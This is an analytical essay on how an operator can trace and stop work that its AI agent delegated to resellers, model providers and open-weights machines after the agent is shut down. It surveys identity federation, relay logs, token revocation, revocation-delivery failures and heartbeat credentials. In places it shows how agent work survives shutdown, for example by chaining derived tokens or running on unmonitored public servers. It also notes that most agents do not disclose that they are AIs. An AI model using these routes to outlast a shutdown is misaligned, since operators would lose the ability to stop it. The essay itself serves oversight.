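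Workload identity federation is a good remedy for shared keys. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* presents service accounts as a way to give each workload its own identity, permissions and audit trail. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes a similar exchange that also accepts certificates. Provider Q could tell A's requests from the rest if A's operator gave each of its five hundred agents a separate service account at Q, but not if all five hundred shared one.

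The method doesn't extend easily to another company's agent. According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, only an administrator of the customer's organisation can set up the rule. Similarly, OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* requires the request to name an identity provider and a service account that the customer has already configured. For R to check a token from A's operator, the reseller would have to register that operator in its own account at R. Agent A could then call R directly at the reseller's expense, which few resellers would want.

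Relays have started to offer their customers the same method. OpenRouter's *Workload Identity Federation*, available only on request, lets an organisation's programs exchange a signed token for a short-lived OpenRouter token. A reseller that did this would have strong evidence that A's operator was calling, and R could have equally strong evidence that the reseller was calling. But R would not learn from either check that the reseller was calling on A's behalf.

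| Field or method | What it identifies | Required? | What the provider checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's `safety_identifier` | An end user | No | Nothing about who the user is |
| Anthropic's `metadata.user_id` | An end user | No | Nothing about who the user is |
| Anthropic's user profile (beta) | An end user, or a company that buys resold access | No | Not the details the platform supplies, though the customer can enrol through a separate portal |
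| Workload identity federation at both companies | A program that uses the customer's account | No, an API key also works | The signature, against a rule the customer set up |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents a way for one company's agent to send a signed identifier through another company's account and have the provider verify it.

### NIST's work on agent identity

US government work on agent identity has so far concentrated on agents inside a single organisation. Many companies follow security guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), written by four NIST staff, asked for comments on a planned demonstration project. It asked what information an agent's identity must include, whether the identity should last only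 as long as one task, and how to issue and revoke an agent's keys. The standards under consideration include SCIM, which automates creating and removing accounts across many systems, so an organisation might use it to revoke an agent's identity everywhere at once.

The project is limited to enterprise uses because an enterprise has more control over its agents and the systems they reach. Booth and colleagues exclude external agents from untrusted sources, at least in the first phase. Agent A is an external agent to provider R. Booth and colleagues ask how to handle authority that an agent exercises "on behalf of" someone else, but they don't mention sub-agents or delegation over several steps.

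NIST's blog post of 27 August, *Back to the Future*, draws on the comments and takes a firmer position on API keys. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who wrote it, warn that sharing credentials between people or between agents leaves gaps in accountability. An API key does not prove identity, since anyone who obtains it can use it. They want each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. For longer chains of calls, they mention Transaction Tokens, a specification under development for passing permission from call to call and narrowing it along the way. They don't mention sub-agents explicitly, and they accept that a business dealing with its customers' agents has little or no control over how those agents identify themselves.

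Booth and three co-authors continued the series on 27 October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Earlier that month, NIST had also published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They include shutting down undesired activity and coordinating with affected parties. The agencies' definition of an agent system includes systems made of several sub-agents and the software that coordinates them. This definition fits sub-agents that an operator runs itself better than it fits a job on R's machines, which the operator's software doesn't control.

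### What a relay replaces, and what it can pass on

A relay makes a new request each time it forwards one. The reseller receives A's request, checks the operator's key and charges the operator's account. It then writes a new request to R and must authenticate with its own key, because R bills the reseller. The identifier reaches R only if the reseller's software copies it into the new request.

Some relays do forward the identifier. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers*, a customer can attach one string to a request, and the gateway puts it in whichever field the chosen provider uses. OpenAI and Meta receive it as `safety_identifier`, and Anthropic receives it as `metadata.user_id`. If the gateway has to switch providers, it sends the same string to the new one. Vercel recommends the feature because a provider that detects abuse can then act against only the traffic carrying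 that string instead of all the customer's traffic. A reseller also wants to protect its account at R, which may be a stronger reason to forward identifiers than any the tracing proposals offer.

A gateway that accepts identifiers can still lose them. When a customer asks for embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), Vercel passes the user string only to OpenAI's models. Cloudflare's gateway lets customers attach their own labels to a request and can add the ID of the logged-in user. According to Cloudflare's *Custom metadata*, the gateway adds no user ID to requests that use a service token, which is how automated programs usually sign in. If a request already has five labels, the gateway may remove the last one to make room for the user ID, even if that label is the agent's identifier.

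Forwarding the string is only part of what a shutdown requires. The reseller also has to record which outgoing request belongs to which incoming one. For Agent A's job, an adequate entry in the reseller's log might look like this, with invented values:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Customer | operator.example |
| Customer's request number | req-5521 |
| Agent identifier received | research-assistant-4:7f3a9c |
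| Provider that accepted the job | R |
| Provider's job number | job-90417 |
| Time sent | 11:00:04 |
| Status at last check | Running |

The most useful entry in the reseller's log is the provider's job number. R's cancel function needs that number and the key of the customer that started the job. The reseller has both, so it can stop A's job by itself, even if R has never received A's identifier. For a shutdown, a reseller that keeps this log but forwards no identifiers is more useful than one that forwards every identifier but keeps no log.

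The log also works if the reseller uses a plain API key at R. The key can't carry a delegation chain or a signature, so R can't verify who is behind the request, but R will still return a job number. The operator would then have to trust the reseller's account of that step. Sweeney, whose company sells software for delegated credentials, ran into the same problem with shopping agents. Many shops recognise a customer only by a session cookie and have no OAuth server, and a shop doesn't see the delegation unless it inspects signatures. He asked the IETF for a standard receipt that is bound to the content of an action and works whether or not the service supports OAuth.

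For A's job, the receipt could be a short statement that the reseller signs and returns at eleven o'clock, containing a hash of the request, R's name and R's job number. R would not have to change its API. The reseller could lie, but R could easily check whether the job number exists and belongs to the reseller's account. An operator that stored the receipt outside A's memory would know at noon where the job was running.

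### Several models behind one name

An operator often can't tell from its own code which company runs the model it calls. One of Vercel's examples uses Anthropic's software library to call a model made by OpenAI. OpenAI's models may run on Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, and Anthropic's on Google's or Amazon's. If the gateway switches providers automatically, two identical requests a minute apart may go to different companies. To find out afterwards which company received a request, the operator needs the gateway's record of that request, not just its general settings.

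A composite system is harder to trace than a gateway because it writes its own requests. R's research service, for example, might use one model to plan the study, a second company's model to read web pages and a third company's to check the figures. The planner writes a new prompt for each step, so A's identifier reaches the second and third companies only if R's software adds it to every prompt it sends them. A six-hour job could easily produce several hundred such requests, and R would need to record all of them under `job-90417` to stop them together.

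In some designs, no single agent's identifier would be correct. If R combined questions from ten customers into one request to save money, the second company would receive work for ten agents at once, but the identifier field has room for only one string. R could send an identifier for the combined request and keep the list of ten agents itself. The second company could then stop the whole request, but only R could remove A's share of it.

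### The job at R through a cooperating reseller

At eleven o'clock, Agent A sends the market study to the reseller with its identifier. The reseller writes the log entry above, copies the identifier into R's user field and starts the job. R now has 400 jobs running under the reseller's account, one of them labeled `research-assistant-4:7f3a9c`.

The operator shuts A down at noon. It has lost A's working memory, including the request number, but it still has the identifier, which it issued, and its bills show a payment to the reseller. It signs in to its account at the reseller and asks for every running job with that identifier. The reseller's software finds one entry and sends R a cancel call for `job-90417`. R accepts the call because it comes from the customer that owns the job, and the other 399 jobs continue. If both companies have automated these steps, the search could take seconds.

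R's copy of the identifier becomes useful if the reseller doesn't respond, perhaps because its support desk is closed. If the operator knows that R has the job, it can write to R directly and quote the identifier, and R will find exactly one match. R still has to decide whether to trust the message, since anyone who has seen the identifier could quote it and R has no public key to check it against. R might ask the reseller to confirm, or suspend the job for an hour while it investigates, which would interrupt one customer's work if the message turned out to be false.

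The trace also works upward. If R notices that the hosted agent is attacking a website, R can report the label to the reseller, which can look up the operator and pass on the warning before anyone has thought of shutting A down.

### The same job through a reseller that forwards nothing

Now suppose the reseller removes the identifier and records only how much each customer spends. Agent A sends the same request at the same time. R again has 400 jobs under the reseller's account, all with the same key and an empty user field.

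At noon the operator contacts the reseller, which can confirm that it received $20 for some work but not which job the money paid for. The operator then writes to R. R can cancel any of the 400 jobs, but it can't tell which one is A's, because every record it could use to sort them has the same value for all 400. It can close the reseller's account and end all 400 jobs, or it can leave them all running. Cancelling one at random would have a 1 in 400 chance of hitting A's job.

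R will probably leave them running. The request comes from a stranger, it concerns one market study, and acting on it would destroy the work of up to 399 paying customers. R might decide differently if A's job were part of a serious attack, but the other customers would then lose their work. Even closing the account might not end the work. If the reseller's software treats the closure as an ordinary failure, it may restart the task from the beginning with another provider.

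A reseller that is unwilling to reveal its customers could use a separate key or service account at R for each of them, without telling R who they are. R could then stop everything under the key assigned to A's operator without affecting the other customers. The reseller would only have to tell the operator which key that is. If the operator had other agents working through the reseller, their jobs would stop too.

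Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to customers of authorised resellers and to the end users of products that include its models, so a company in the position of A's operator would be subject to Anthropic's rules even though Anthropic may never learn its name. Such rules give the provider grounds to demand information from the reseller, but the provider can't use them to identify which job to stop while it waits for an answer.

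### Resold access and guesses from behaviour

Some resellers sell access without permission, which gives them good reason to hide their customers. They are unlikely to forward an accurate identifier, and their customers may not want them to.

Anthropic described such resale from the provider's side in its account of the distillation campaigns, in which three rival laboratories copied its models' abilities. The laboratories used commercial proxy services, which spread their traffic over many fraudulent accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

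Anthropic's investigators still connected the accounts, and the company has since built systems to recognise such campaigns automatically. Providers can therefore link accounts without any identifier, at least when there is a lot of traffic to compare. The hashes in Anthropic's user profiles might be another way to link them. If two platforms hashed the same customer's email address by the same method, the hashes would match, and a provider could tell that both served the same customer. But a platform can leave the hash out or make one up.

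Linking accounts to one organisation is a different task from finding one agent's job, and doing the first well can make the second harder. The operator's five hundred research assistants run on the same machines, use the same payment card and start from nearly the same instructions. A system that links accounts by these features would correctly group all five hundred but have little left to distinguish A from the rest. It could also group strangers by mistake, because two customers of the same proxy network may share its network addresses and payment method and so look like one customer.

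The risk of a wrong match also depends on how many jobs the provider searches. Suppose that R has 50,000 jobs running at noon and a matching system that recognises A's job 95% of the time and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 others. Those rates are invented and probably generous. A search of all 50,000 jobs would produce about 50 false matches along with, most likely, the right one:

- share of matches that are correct = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 49,999 × 0.001) ≈ 2%

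If R knows that the job came through the reseller, it has to search only 400:

- share of matches that are correct = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 399 × 0.001) ≈ 70%

Learning the reseller's name therefore improves the result far more than any likely improvement in the matching system. But about three in ten matches would still be somebody else's job. R might accept that error rate for choosing which jobs a person reviews first. It would be a poor basis for ending jobs automatically, especially since the customers who lost their work would have done nothing except use the same reseller.

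The text of the task may give the operator a better clue than anything in A's behaviour. If the operator kept a copy of the prompt that A sent, it could give R a long, distinctive sentence to search for. An exact match among 400 jobs would be very strong evidence that R had found the right one. But R would need to have kept its customers' prompts and be willing to search them for a stranger. The search would also fail if a reseller rewrote the prompt before forwarding it, as a composite system does.

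## Whether withdrawing permission stops work already under way

Suppose the reseller cooperates, and by 12:02 p.m. Agent A's operator knows that provider R is running A's market study as `job-90417`. The operator sends R a stop order, and R confirms that it is genuine. Whether the study stops still depends on what R does with the order.

### What a stop order can do

R can refuse new requests that rely on A's permission, remove A's jobs from its queue, interrupt a job that is already running, or undo what a job has done. Refusing new requests is the easiest, since R already checks requests as they arrive. But that may not stop the study, which arrived at eleven o'clock and may never send R another request.

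Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that jobs get harder to stop as they advance. A provider can often discard a job it hasn't accepted yet. Once accepted, the job may have an entry in a queue that survives a restart. Once running, it may have passed credentials to other programs, and near the end a cancellation may arrive at the same moment as the job's final action. In one of their examples, a task puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a provider. The operator's software then receives a successful reply to its cancel request, revokes the task's token and detects that the local process has exited. All three suggest the task is over, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

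Interrupting a running job is unreliable even on one machine. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks by cancelling a run while one of its tools was working. In all six, the tool could still complete its action after the caller had been told of the cancellation. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread. Three of those five cancelled cleanly when the tool used Python's asynchronous style instead, a programming choice that an operator would probably never see. In three frameworks, the action could also happen after the caller had received a timeout error, and in a fourth the caller had to wait past the deadline while the action went ahead. Khan used small programs designed to expose these faults, with no AI model involved, so the tests show that the faults exist but not how often they matter. The damage is usually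 limited to the one action in progress.

Khan also tested Temporal, a system for running long jobs reliably. A job that sent heartbeats, regular messages confirming that it was still running, received the cancellation and did not carry out its action. The same job without heartbeats carried out its action after the caller had seen the cancellation, because Temporal delivers cancellations to a job only through its heartbeats. A six-hour job therefore needs to send heartbeats regularly if anyone is to interrupt it.

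None of this undoes earlier effects. R could delete a draft of the study, but it couldn't recall an email the hosted agent had sent. Zhou and Zhang also point out that a stored copy of a result can remain after access to its source is lost, so the agent may still have the contents of a file it can no longer open.

### Withdrawing a token

A cancel call stops one job that the operator has found. Withdrawing the agent's permission may also stop work the operator hasn't found, as long as the services involved are notified of the withdrawal.

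OAuth has a standard way to ask an authorization server to invalidate a particular token. A service that checks every token with that server will refuse the invalidated one from then on, but a service that verifies the signature itself won't detect the revocation. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes revocation as extremely hard or even impossible when the recipient can fully check a token without outside help, and notes that any intermediary adds delay.

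Asking a central server for a new token at each step adds little delay compared with the length of a long job. *CAPMAS* (2026) simulated delegation chains in which each network trip took 20 milliseconds, and this approach took about twice as long as methods that didn't need the server. That might matter for an agent making thousands of quick calls, but hardly for one handing over six hours of work.

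Revoking one token may not affect the tokens obtained with it. The token-exchange standard does not require a lasting link between the token a program submits and the one it receives, according to *ResidualAuth* (2026), so the effect depends on the server. In Vault, HashiCorp's software for managing secrets, revoking a parent token normally revokes its child tokens and anything leased under them, but Vault also allows "orphan" tokens, which have no parent and so survive.

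When an authorization server revokes something, it can also notify services instead of waiting for them to check. South's survey describes two OpenID Foundation protocols for this. The Shared Signals Framework passes on security events, including revocations, almost immediately. OpenID Provider Commands lets a login provider instruct a service to end a particular account's session. Both work only if the sender knows which services to notify, and A's operator may not have known about R until the reseller named it.

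Revocation doesn't require a list of recipients when tokens are short-lived. If a token lasts five minutes and the server refuses to renew it after a revocation, it will soon expire for every service. How soon depends on the rules for issuing the next token.

### The longest delay without a signal

Suppose nobody sends a signal, and each token lasts for a time *T*. The holder of a token can exchange it for a successor. The server that issues the successor checks only that the old token is still valid, not whether the operator has withdrawn the original, or root, permission. The system allows a sequence of *n* such derived tokens.

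In the worst case, a server issues the first derived token just before the operator withdraws the root permission. That token works until *T*. Just before it expires, the holder exchanges it for a second, which works until 2*T*, and so on until the *n*th token expires at *nT*. If the system sets no limit on *n*, the holder can keep renewing its access forever.

Adding a rule that no token may outlive its parent cuts the longest delay from *nT* to *T*. The holder can still obtain a second token just before *T*, but that token and every later one must also expire by *T*.

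These limits apply to how long somebody can present valid permission. If a provider checks permission only when a job starts, a job that starts at the last moment adds its full running time, *J*. With four derived tokens and a six-hour job, the longest delays in minutes are:

| | *T* = 60 | *T* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission survives, successors get a full new lifetime (*nT*) | 240 | 20 |
| Permission survives, no token outlives its parent (*T*) | 60 | 5 |
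| Work continues, successors get a full new lifetime (*nT* + *J*) | 600 | 380 |
| Work continues, no token outlives its parent (*T* + *J*) | 420 | 365 |

Together, the expiry rule and the shorter lifetime cut how long permission lasts after it is withdrawn from four hours to five minutes. The work itself can still continue for six hours and five minutes in the best case, because nearly all of that time is the job's own running time. To reduce it, the provider has to check permission while the job is running. Under the stricter rule, the job would then need regular renewals from the root, because a root token that lasted all six hours would bring back the long delay in ending permission.

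### Why tokens narrowed offline are hard to revoke

South's survey describes revocation as a largely unsolved problem that is worst for tokens whose permissions were narrowed offline. If a user revokes the main agent's access, there is no clear and immediate way to extend the revocation down a chain of these tokens, because the issuer has no record of who holds them and services accept them without checking with the issuer.

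Such tokens satisfy the stricter expiry rule automatically. No holder can remove a condition, so the first expiry time still applies to every later version, and the limit is *T* however long the chain becomes. A service that learns of the withdrawal can also refuse the original token and every version derived from it at once. Every narrowed macaroon, for instance, still contains the random number from the original, so the service needs only that number to recognize them all. However, it is difficult to notify every service that might receive one of these tokens.

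Since nobody can guarantee prompt revocation, South recommends also limiting the number of times an agent can use a credential. An expiry time is a poor limit for a fast agent. In one setting, *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulates an agent that performs 100 operations per tick, the simulation's unit of time. A 60-tick expiry alone would allow it up to 6,000 operations, whereas a limit of 50 uses would stop it within the first tick. But a use limit might not help with A's job, because R may count the whole six-hour study as one use.

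### A signal that arrives but changes nothing

A pushed signal can fail after the recipient has confirmed it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied this in systems where programs called gateways check an agent's tool calls. They divide a revocation into six stages:

- **C0:** the authorization server records it.
- **C1:** the server queues a signed message about it.
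- **C2:** the receiver acknowledges the message.
- **C3:** the receiver verifies and stores the message.
- **C4:** every gateway starts refusing the agent's calls and returns a receipt.
- **C5:** none of the agent's calls takes effect during a set observation period.

Liu and colleagues' main experiment used 16 cloud machines, eight of them gateways. Receiver A passed revocations to four gateways and receiver B to the other four. In each of 30 rounds, the researchers revoked an agent's permission and then replayed 225 calls, each of which would create a file or a database entry. When every link worked, the gateways refused all 225. Then a network rule cut receiver B off from its gateways. Receiver B still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, and every one took effect. After the researchers removed the rule, the gateways again refused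 every call. A second set of 16 machines gave identical results.

Just under half the calls got through because of how the researchers divided them between the two receivers, so the figure doesn't measure how often such failures happen in practice. The experiment does show that revocation can fail completely at some gateways even when the message has been acknowledged and stored. Liu and colleagues also prove that no monitor can do better with the same evidence. A successful revocation and a failed one can look identical up to C3, so a monitor that sees only those stages must give the same answer for both.

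The researchers repeated the test with a live agent running OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 mini model on ten file and database tasks, and revoked its permission after its first tool call. When the revocation signal reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls over 20 runs, all of which the gateways refused. When the signal didn't reach them, the agent made 344 more calls, which all went through and caused 145 changes. The agent completed its task in only four of all 60 runs, so the number of changes is weak evidence of what a more capable agent would do.

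Polling for messages as well as receiving them by push may not fix the problem. Keycloak, the server in these tests, allowed both, but once a receiver has acknowledged a pushed message, the message is no longer pending and polling won't fetch it again.

An email from R saying it has "processed" the stop order would correspond roughly to C2 or C3. A's operator should ask for confirmation from the machine that runs the job, then watch its own file service for further reads by the hosted agent.

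When every call goes through one checkpoint, there are fewer places where an old permission might still be accepted. The broker that Dantuluri and Sundi built checks each tool call against its own list of revoked tokens, and revoking a token also invalidates any tokens derived from it. One of their 11 attacks on the broker used a token derived from a revoked one, and the broker refused it. This was a single scripted test on one system, and it covered a call made after revocation, not one already in progress.

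Other systems do worse on this point. Dantuluri and Sundi surveyed four agent frameworks and protocols and found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen had no built-in way to make a revocation reach the places that enforce it. None of the nine standards they reviewed fully provided one either. They rate MCP inconsistently, listing partial support for revocation in one table and none in another.

### Recruited agents that serve several callers

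So far, R's hosted agent has worked only for Agent A. Now suppose it is a shared research agent that another company's agent, Agent B, may also use. If the operator withdraws A's permission and R shuts down everything below A in the delegation chain, B loses the shared agent too.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat permissions as a graph, in which each arrow represents one party's permission to another. An agent stays authorised as long as at least one unbroken path of permission connects it to a trusted starting point. If *G* is the whole graph and *e* is the withdrawn arrow, the agents that lose their permission are:

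- (agents reachable in *G*) minus (agents reachable in *G* without *e*)

When the operator withdraws A's arrow to the research agent, the agent keeps its permission because B's arrow still reaches it. If the research agent had started a sub-agent under A's permission alone, that sub-agent would lose its permission, even if it ran at a third company.

The VERA paper tested the rule on records of 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, each run 20 times. Thirteen of the 25 included an agent with more than one caller. In all 320 withdrawals where a shared agent still had another path, VERA preserved the agent, while a rule that revoked everything below the withdrawn arrow disabled it. A rule that stopped at the edge of one company's systems missed some affected agents in all 880 cases where the effects crossed that edge. VERA's perfect score is unsurprising, because the test used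 VERA's own rule to define the right answer. The failures of the simpler rules are more informative, although the researchers designed the workflows and don't claim to know how common sharing is.

If the operators of A and B both withdraw permission at noon, software that checks each withdrawal separately will find the other path intact, so combining the two lists of affected agents would disable nothing. In randomly generated graphs, this method left at least one agent wrongly authorised in about 21% of the combined withdrawals that the researchers sampled. Removing both arrows before checking which agents remain reachable avoids the error.

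VERA determines which agents keep their permission, but not which jobs those agents must drop. R's research agent could remain authorised through B and carry on with A's market study. Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, a job that began under A's permission may continue only if another current permission independently covers the same remaining operation, and the system must record the switch. B's permission to use the research agent for its own projects wouldn't cover A's study, so the agent would drop the study and continue to work for B.

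Their protocol first withdraws the root permission, then has each provider block further actions that depend on it. It certifies that the withdrawn permission can cause nothing new only after providers have also accounted for messages still in transit between them. In scripted tests without real providers, a scheduled action still took effect in two runs that only sent a cancellation, and in one that withdrew the permission but had no block at the provider. Runs with both the withdrawal and the block rejected the action, including one after a restart. If a provider supplies no usable evidence, the result is "indeterminate", however long the operator waits. This avoids treating silence as success, but an operator whose work passes through one uncooperative provider may never get a certificate.

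VERA does not deliver the withdrawal to the companies that must act on it, so everything in the receiver experiment could still go wrong.

### Restricting an agent before withdrawing its permission

R may be reluctant to end a customer's job based on a message it can't fully verify. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) describes a less drastic response, which limits what an agent can do while its credentials remain valid.

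Their model separates the permissions an agent has received from those it may currently use. Suppose Agent A delegates to B, B delegates to C, and C may read and write some data. If a monitor reports that an attacker may have compromised A, the policy might let C continue to read but refuse its writes, without anyone revoking C's token. Restrictions can also pass up the chain. If C reads a page that contains malicious instructions, the policy can restrict the part of B's work that depends on C and leave B's other tasks alone.

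After somebody withdraws a permission, VERA works out who is affected. Agent-ZTA can act earlier, on a suspicion, and can restrict particular operations instead of disabling an agent. A's shutdown at noon could serve as the reported event. R could then let the hosted agent finish reading public web pages but stop it from buying data or recruiting more agents while R and the operator worked out who had authority over the job. If the stop order turned out to be false, R could lift the restrictions without the customer losing any work.

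R couldn't base this on an exchanged token alone, because the token-exchange standard treats earlier actors such as A as information only. It would also need a separate, trustworthy record of the chain and up-to-date information about A's condition. When the information about A is missing or out of date, Agent-ZTA refuses the affected operation by default, which Khan and Syed acknowledge makes the system less available. The model applies only when an agent requests an operation, so it doesn't cancel one already in progress. Khan and Syed report no measurements, and it is unclear whether Agent-ZTA would work better than an ordinary policy system given the same information about the chain.

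### Work that stops unless its permission is renewed

The methods above all require someone to send a message after the shutdown. The alternative is to give delegated tasks short-term permission that must be renewed for them to continue. When the operator stops A, the renewals stop too, and the tasks end when their current permission expires, without anyone having to find them.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a version for agents that create sub-agents. A sub-agent's credential stays valid only while its parent periodically proves that it is still running. A service can use a stored public key and its own clock to check how recent the proof is, without a network connection to a central authority. According to Deochake, revocation methods that require such a connection can leave sub-agents running for minutes to hours after their operator has shut them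 down.

The same mechanism also stops honest work whenever renewal fails. Suppose each permission lasts for a time *L*, and the agent renews it every *P* minutes. If the operator stops the agent just after a renewal, the work can continue for *L*. If the renewing service breaks down just before a renewal is due, the work has only *L* − *P* left:

- longest delay after a shutdown = *L*
- shortest breakdown that can stop honest work = *L* − *P*

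With permission that lasts 15 minutes and renewals every five, leftover work stops within 15 minutes, but a ten-minute breakdown of the renewal service can stop work that everybody still wants. If permission lasted an hour, work would survive a breakdown of nearly 55 minutes, but leftover work could also run for up to an hour. More frequent renewals help only slightly, because work can't be guaranteed to survive a breakdown longer than the permission lasts. An operator who wants leftover work to stop quickly therefore needs a very reliable renewal service.

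If A's operator used one service to renew permission for all five hundred of its research assistants, a single fault in that service could end their delegated jobs at every provider, and so could an attacker who kept it offline. Backup services would reduce the risk, but the operator would have to switch off every one of them when it shut A down. A simpler precaution is for providers to pause a job when its permission lapses and keep the partial results for a few hours, so that an honest customer would lose some time but not the work.

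The provider also has to check for renewals throughout the job, and a relay must not renew in its own name after A has stopped. Some work should continue after its agent ends. If A had handed over the study and then finished normally, the operator would need to take over the renewals. The Singapore document's advice to decide in advance what happens to an agent's credentials applies here, because under this scheme the work ends if no one has made that decision.

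### Agent A's six-hour job after noon

What happens to the study, which is due to finish at 5 p.m., depends mostly on whether anyone checks the permission again:

| What happens at noon | Effect on the job at R |
|---|---|
| The operator revokes A's token, but R checked it only at eleven | It runs until 5 p.m. |
| The operator's file service also refuses the delegation chain | It loses the market-data folder at its next read, but can use public web pages until 5 p.m. |
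| R acknowledges a revocation signal that never reaches the machine running the job | It runs until 5 p.m. |
| R cancels `job-90417` | It stops at its next checkpoint, though an action in progress may finish |
| A's 15-minute renewals stop, and R checks for them throughout | It stops by about 12:15 p.m., apart from any action in progress |

In the first case, the token's lifetime doesn't affect this job, since R never checks the token again, but it does affect whether somebody can start another. Suppose the hosted agent can obtain four derived tokens in a row, each valid for a full 60 minutes, with the first issued just before noon. It could start a second six-hour job just before 4 p.m., which would run until almost 10 p.m. If no token could expire later than its parent, the agent could start a second job no later than just before 1 p.m. If tokens also lasted only five minutes, that limit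 would be just before 12:05 p.m.

Renewal gives the operator the best result at noon, since it works even if the operator has never heard of R. But it could give the worst result on a day when nobody wants to stop anything. If the renewing service went down at 4 p.m. and stayed down for 20 minutes, R would stop the study less than an hour before it was due to finish. The operator might still have to pay for the five hours of computing, and if R had kept no partial results, it would have to start the study again.

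## What remains traceable when the recruited model has open weights

Every way of stopping the study at R relies on R, a company that runs the model, numbers each job and can check permission. Agent A's other leftover work uses an open-weights model on a rented machine that calls provider S, and there may be no such company running that model. The laboratory that released the model never sees the requests, so who could find and stop the work depends on whose computer the model runs on.

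### Hosted, rented and private machines

Many companies run open-weights models on their own computers and sell access to them. Like the provider of a closed model, such a company receives the prompts, bills an account, and can cancel a job or block a key, so identifiers and stop orders would work there about as well as at R. The main difference is that the model's name reveals less about where it is running. OpenAI's closed models run on only a few companies' computers, but any company can host a model from Meta's open-weights Llama family. An operator that knew only that A had used Llama would have many companies to ask.

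On a rented machine, the customer installs the model and the rental firm supplies only the computer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that such firms already record the type of chips, hours of use, power draw and network traffic, for purposes such as billing and fraud detection. These records don't normally include prompts. The firm knows that a customer is keeping a chip busy, but not which agent started the work or why. It can still stop the work by switching off the machine, even if the software has no working cancel function.

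If A rented the machine through its operator's cloud account, the operator can find it in the list of running machines and stop it within a minute, without any tracing. If A opened a new account with its own email address, the firm would treat the operator as someone with no authority over that account. In either case, suspending the machine is better than deleting it, because the disk may contain the key for S and a record of anything else the model started.

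Private hardware is easy to deal with if the operator owns it and knows which machine to switch off, but if someone else owns it, there may be no company to ask. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that a 293-day internet scan found 175,108 publicly accessible servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a free program for running open-weights models. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from its own machine, but changing one setting opens it to everyone. An agent could use one of these servers without an account, and the owner might notice only a higher electricity bill.

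Work on such a server would continue after A stopped only if an agent program on the same machine were producing the next step. That is plausible for many of these servers, since over 48% advertised support for tool calls, which connect a model to other software.

SentinelLABS says a cloud company can disable a machine or revoke its credentials, but these options often don't exist for home networks or small rented servers. A cheap rented machine may therefore be nearly as hard to stop as a private one. The researchers couldn't classify the network for 16% to 19% of the results, depending on the method. An internet provider usually knows which subscriber had an address, so the owner may still be traceable. The provider could also cut the connection, but a model that already had its task and files could keep working offline. The scan also missed every model kept off the public internet.

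| Where the model runs | Who sees the prompts | Who could receive a stop order | What they can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | The company | The company | The job, the key or the account |
| Rented machine | Usually only the customer | The rental firm | The machine or the account |
| Operator's own hardware | The operator, if it keeps logs | The operator | The machine |
| Someone else's hardware | The owner, if they keep logs | The owner, if anyone can find them | The machine |

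### A certificate that the agent requests for itself

On a rented or private machine, no hosting company can issue the model's ID. For such cases, Chan and colleagues imagine an automatic system for issuing IDs, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues free HTTPS certificates. It would work with the software that people already use to run models and agents. Without it, they would lose access to any service that required IDs, or have to move to a hosting company.

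A website that wants a certificate from Let's Encrypt first has to show that it controls its domain, for example by publishing a value that Let's Encrypt has chosen. Let's Encrypt then signs a statement linking the domain to the website's public key. An equivalent for the model on the rented machine might work like this:

1. The software on the machine creates a private key and a matching public key.
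2. It sends the certificate service the public key and a proposed identifier, and lists Agent A as its ancestor.
3. The service replies with a random number, which the software signs with the private key.
4. The service checks the signature and issues a certificate linking the identifier to the public key.
5. The software signs each request to S, which checks the signature and the certificate.

S can then be confident that whoever sent the request controls the private key. S could recognise the same sender later at a different network address, and a stranger who copied only the identifier would fail the check. But the software supplies everything else in the ID, and the certificate alone doesn't show that it is true. The certificate service can't confirm that A is the ancestor unless A also signed the request, and it can't determine which model is running. Chan and colleagues want a fine-tuned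 model to have a new system identifier. A company that offers fine-tuning can arrange this, but nobody oversees what people do to a model on their own machines. The software could also request a thousand certificates and use a different one for each call.

The certificate doesn't guarantee that a stop order from the operator will work. The operator could send the order to a contact address, if the certificate lists one. Even if the certificate service had tested that address by emailing a link, the test would show only that a person or program opened the email. It wouldn't show that the contact still reads messages, can reach the machine or would agree to switch it off. The service could revoke the certificate, and S might then refuse further calls, but the model would keep running. Similarly, a fraudulent shop can have a valid HTTPS certificate, because the certificate only confirms that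 the browser has reached the right domain.

A stronger certificate would link the agent to a person or company, much as a number plate connects a car to its driver, a comparison made by Chan and colleagues (2025). The operator or a court would then have somebody to send the order to. But a computer can check control of a domain in seconds, while checking a person's identity is slower, costs more and is easier to get wrong, so the scheme would lose some of the convenience that made Let's Encrypt attractive.

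### Services that turn away unidentified agents

If services began to demand such certificates, few current agents could comply. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, that signs its web requests. For 21 of the 30, it found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Six presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser and used home or local network addresses, so a service might not recognise them as agents.

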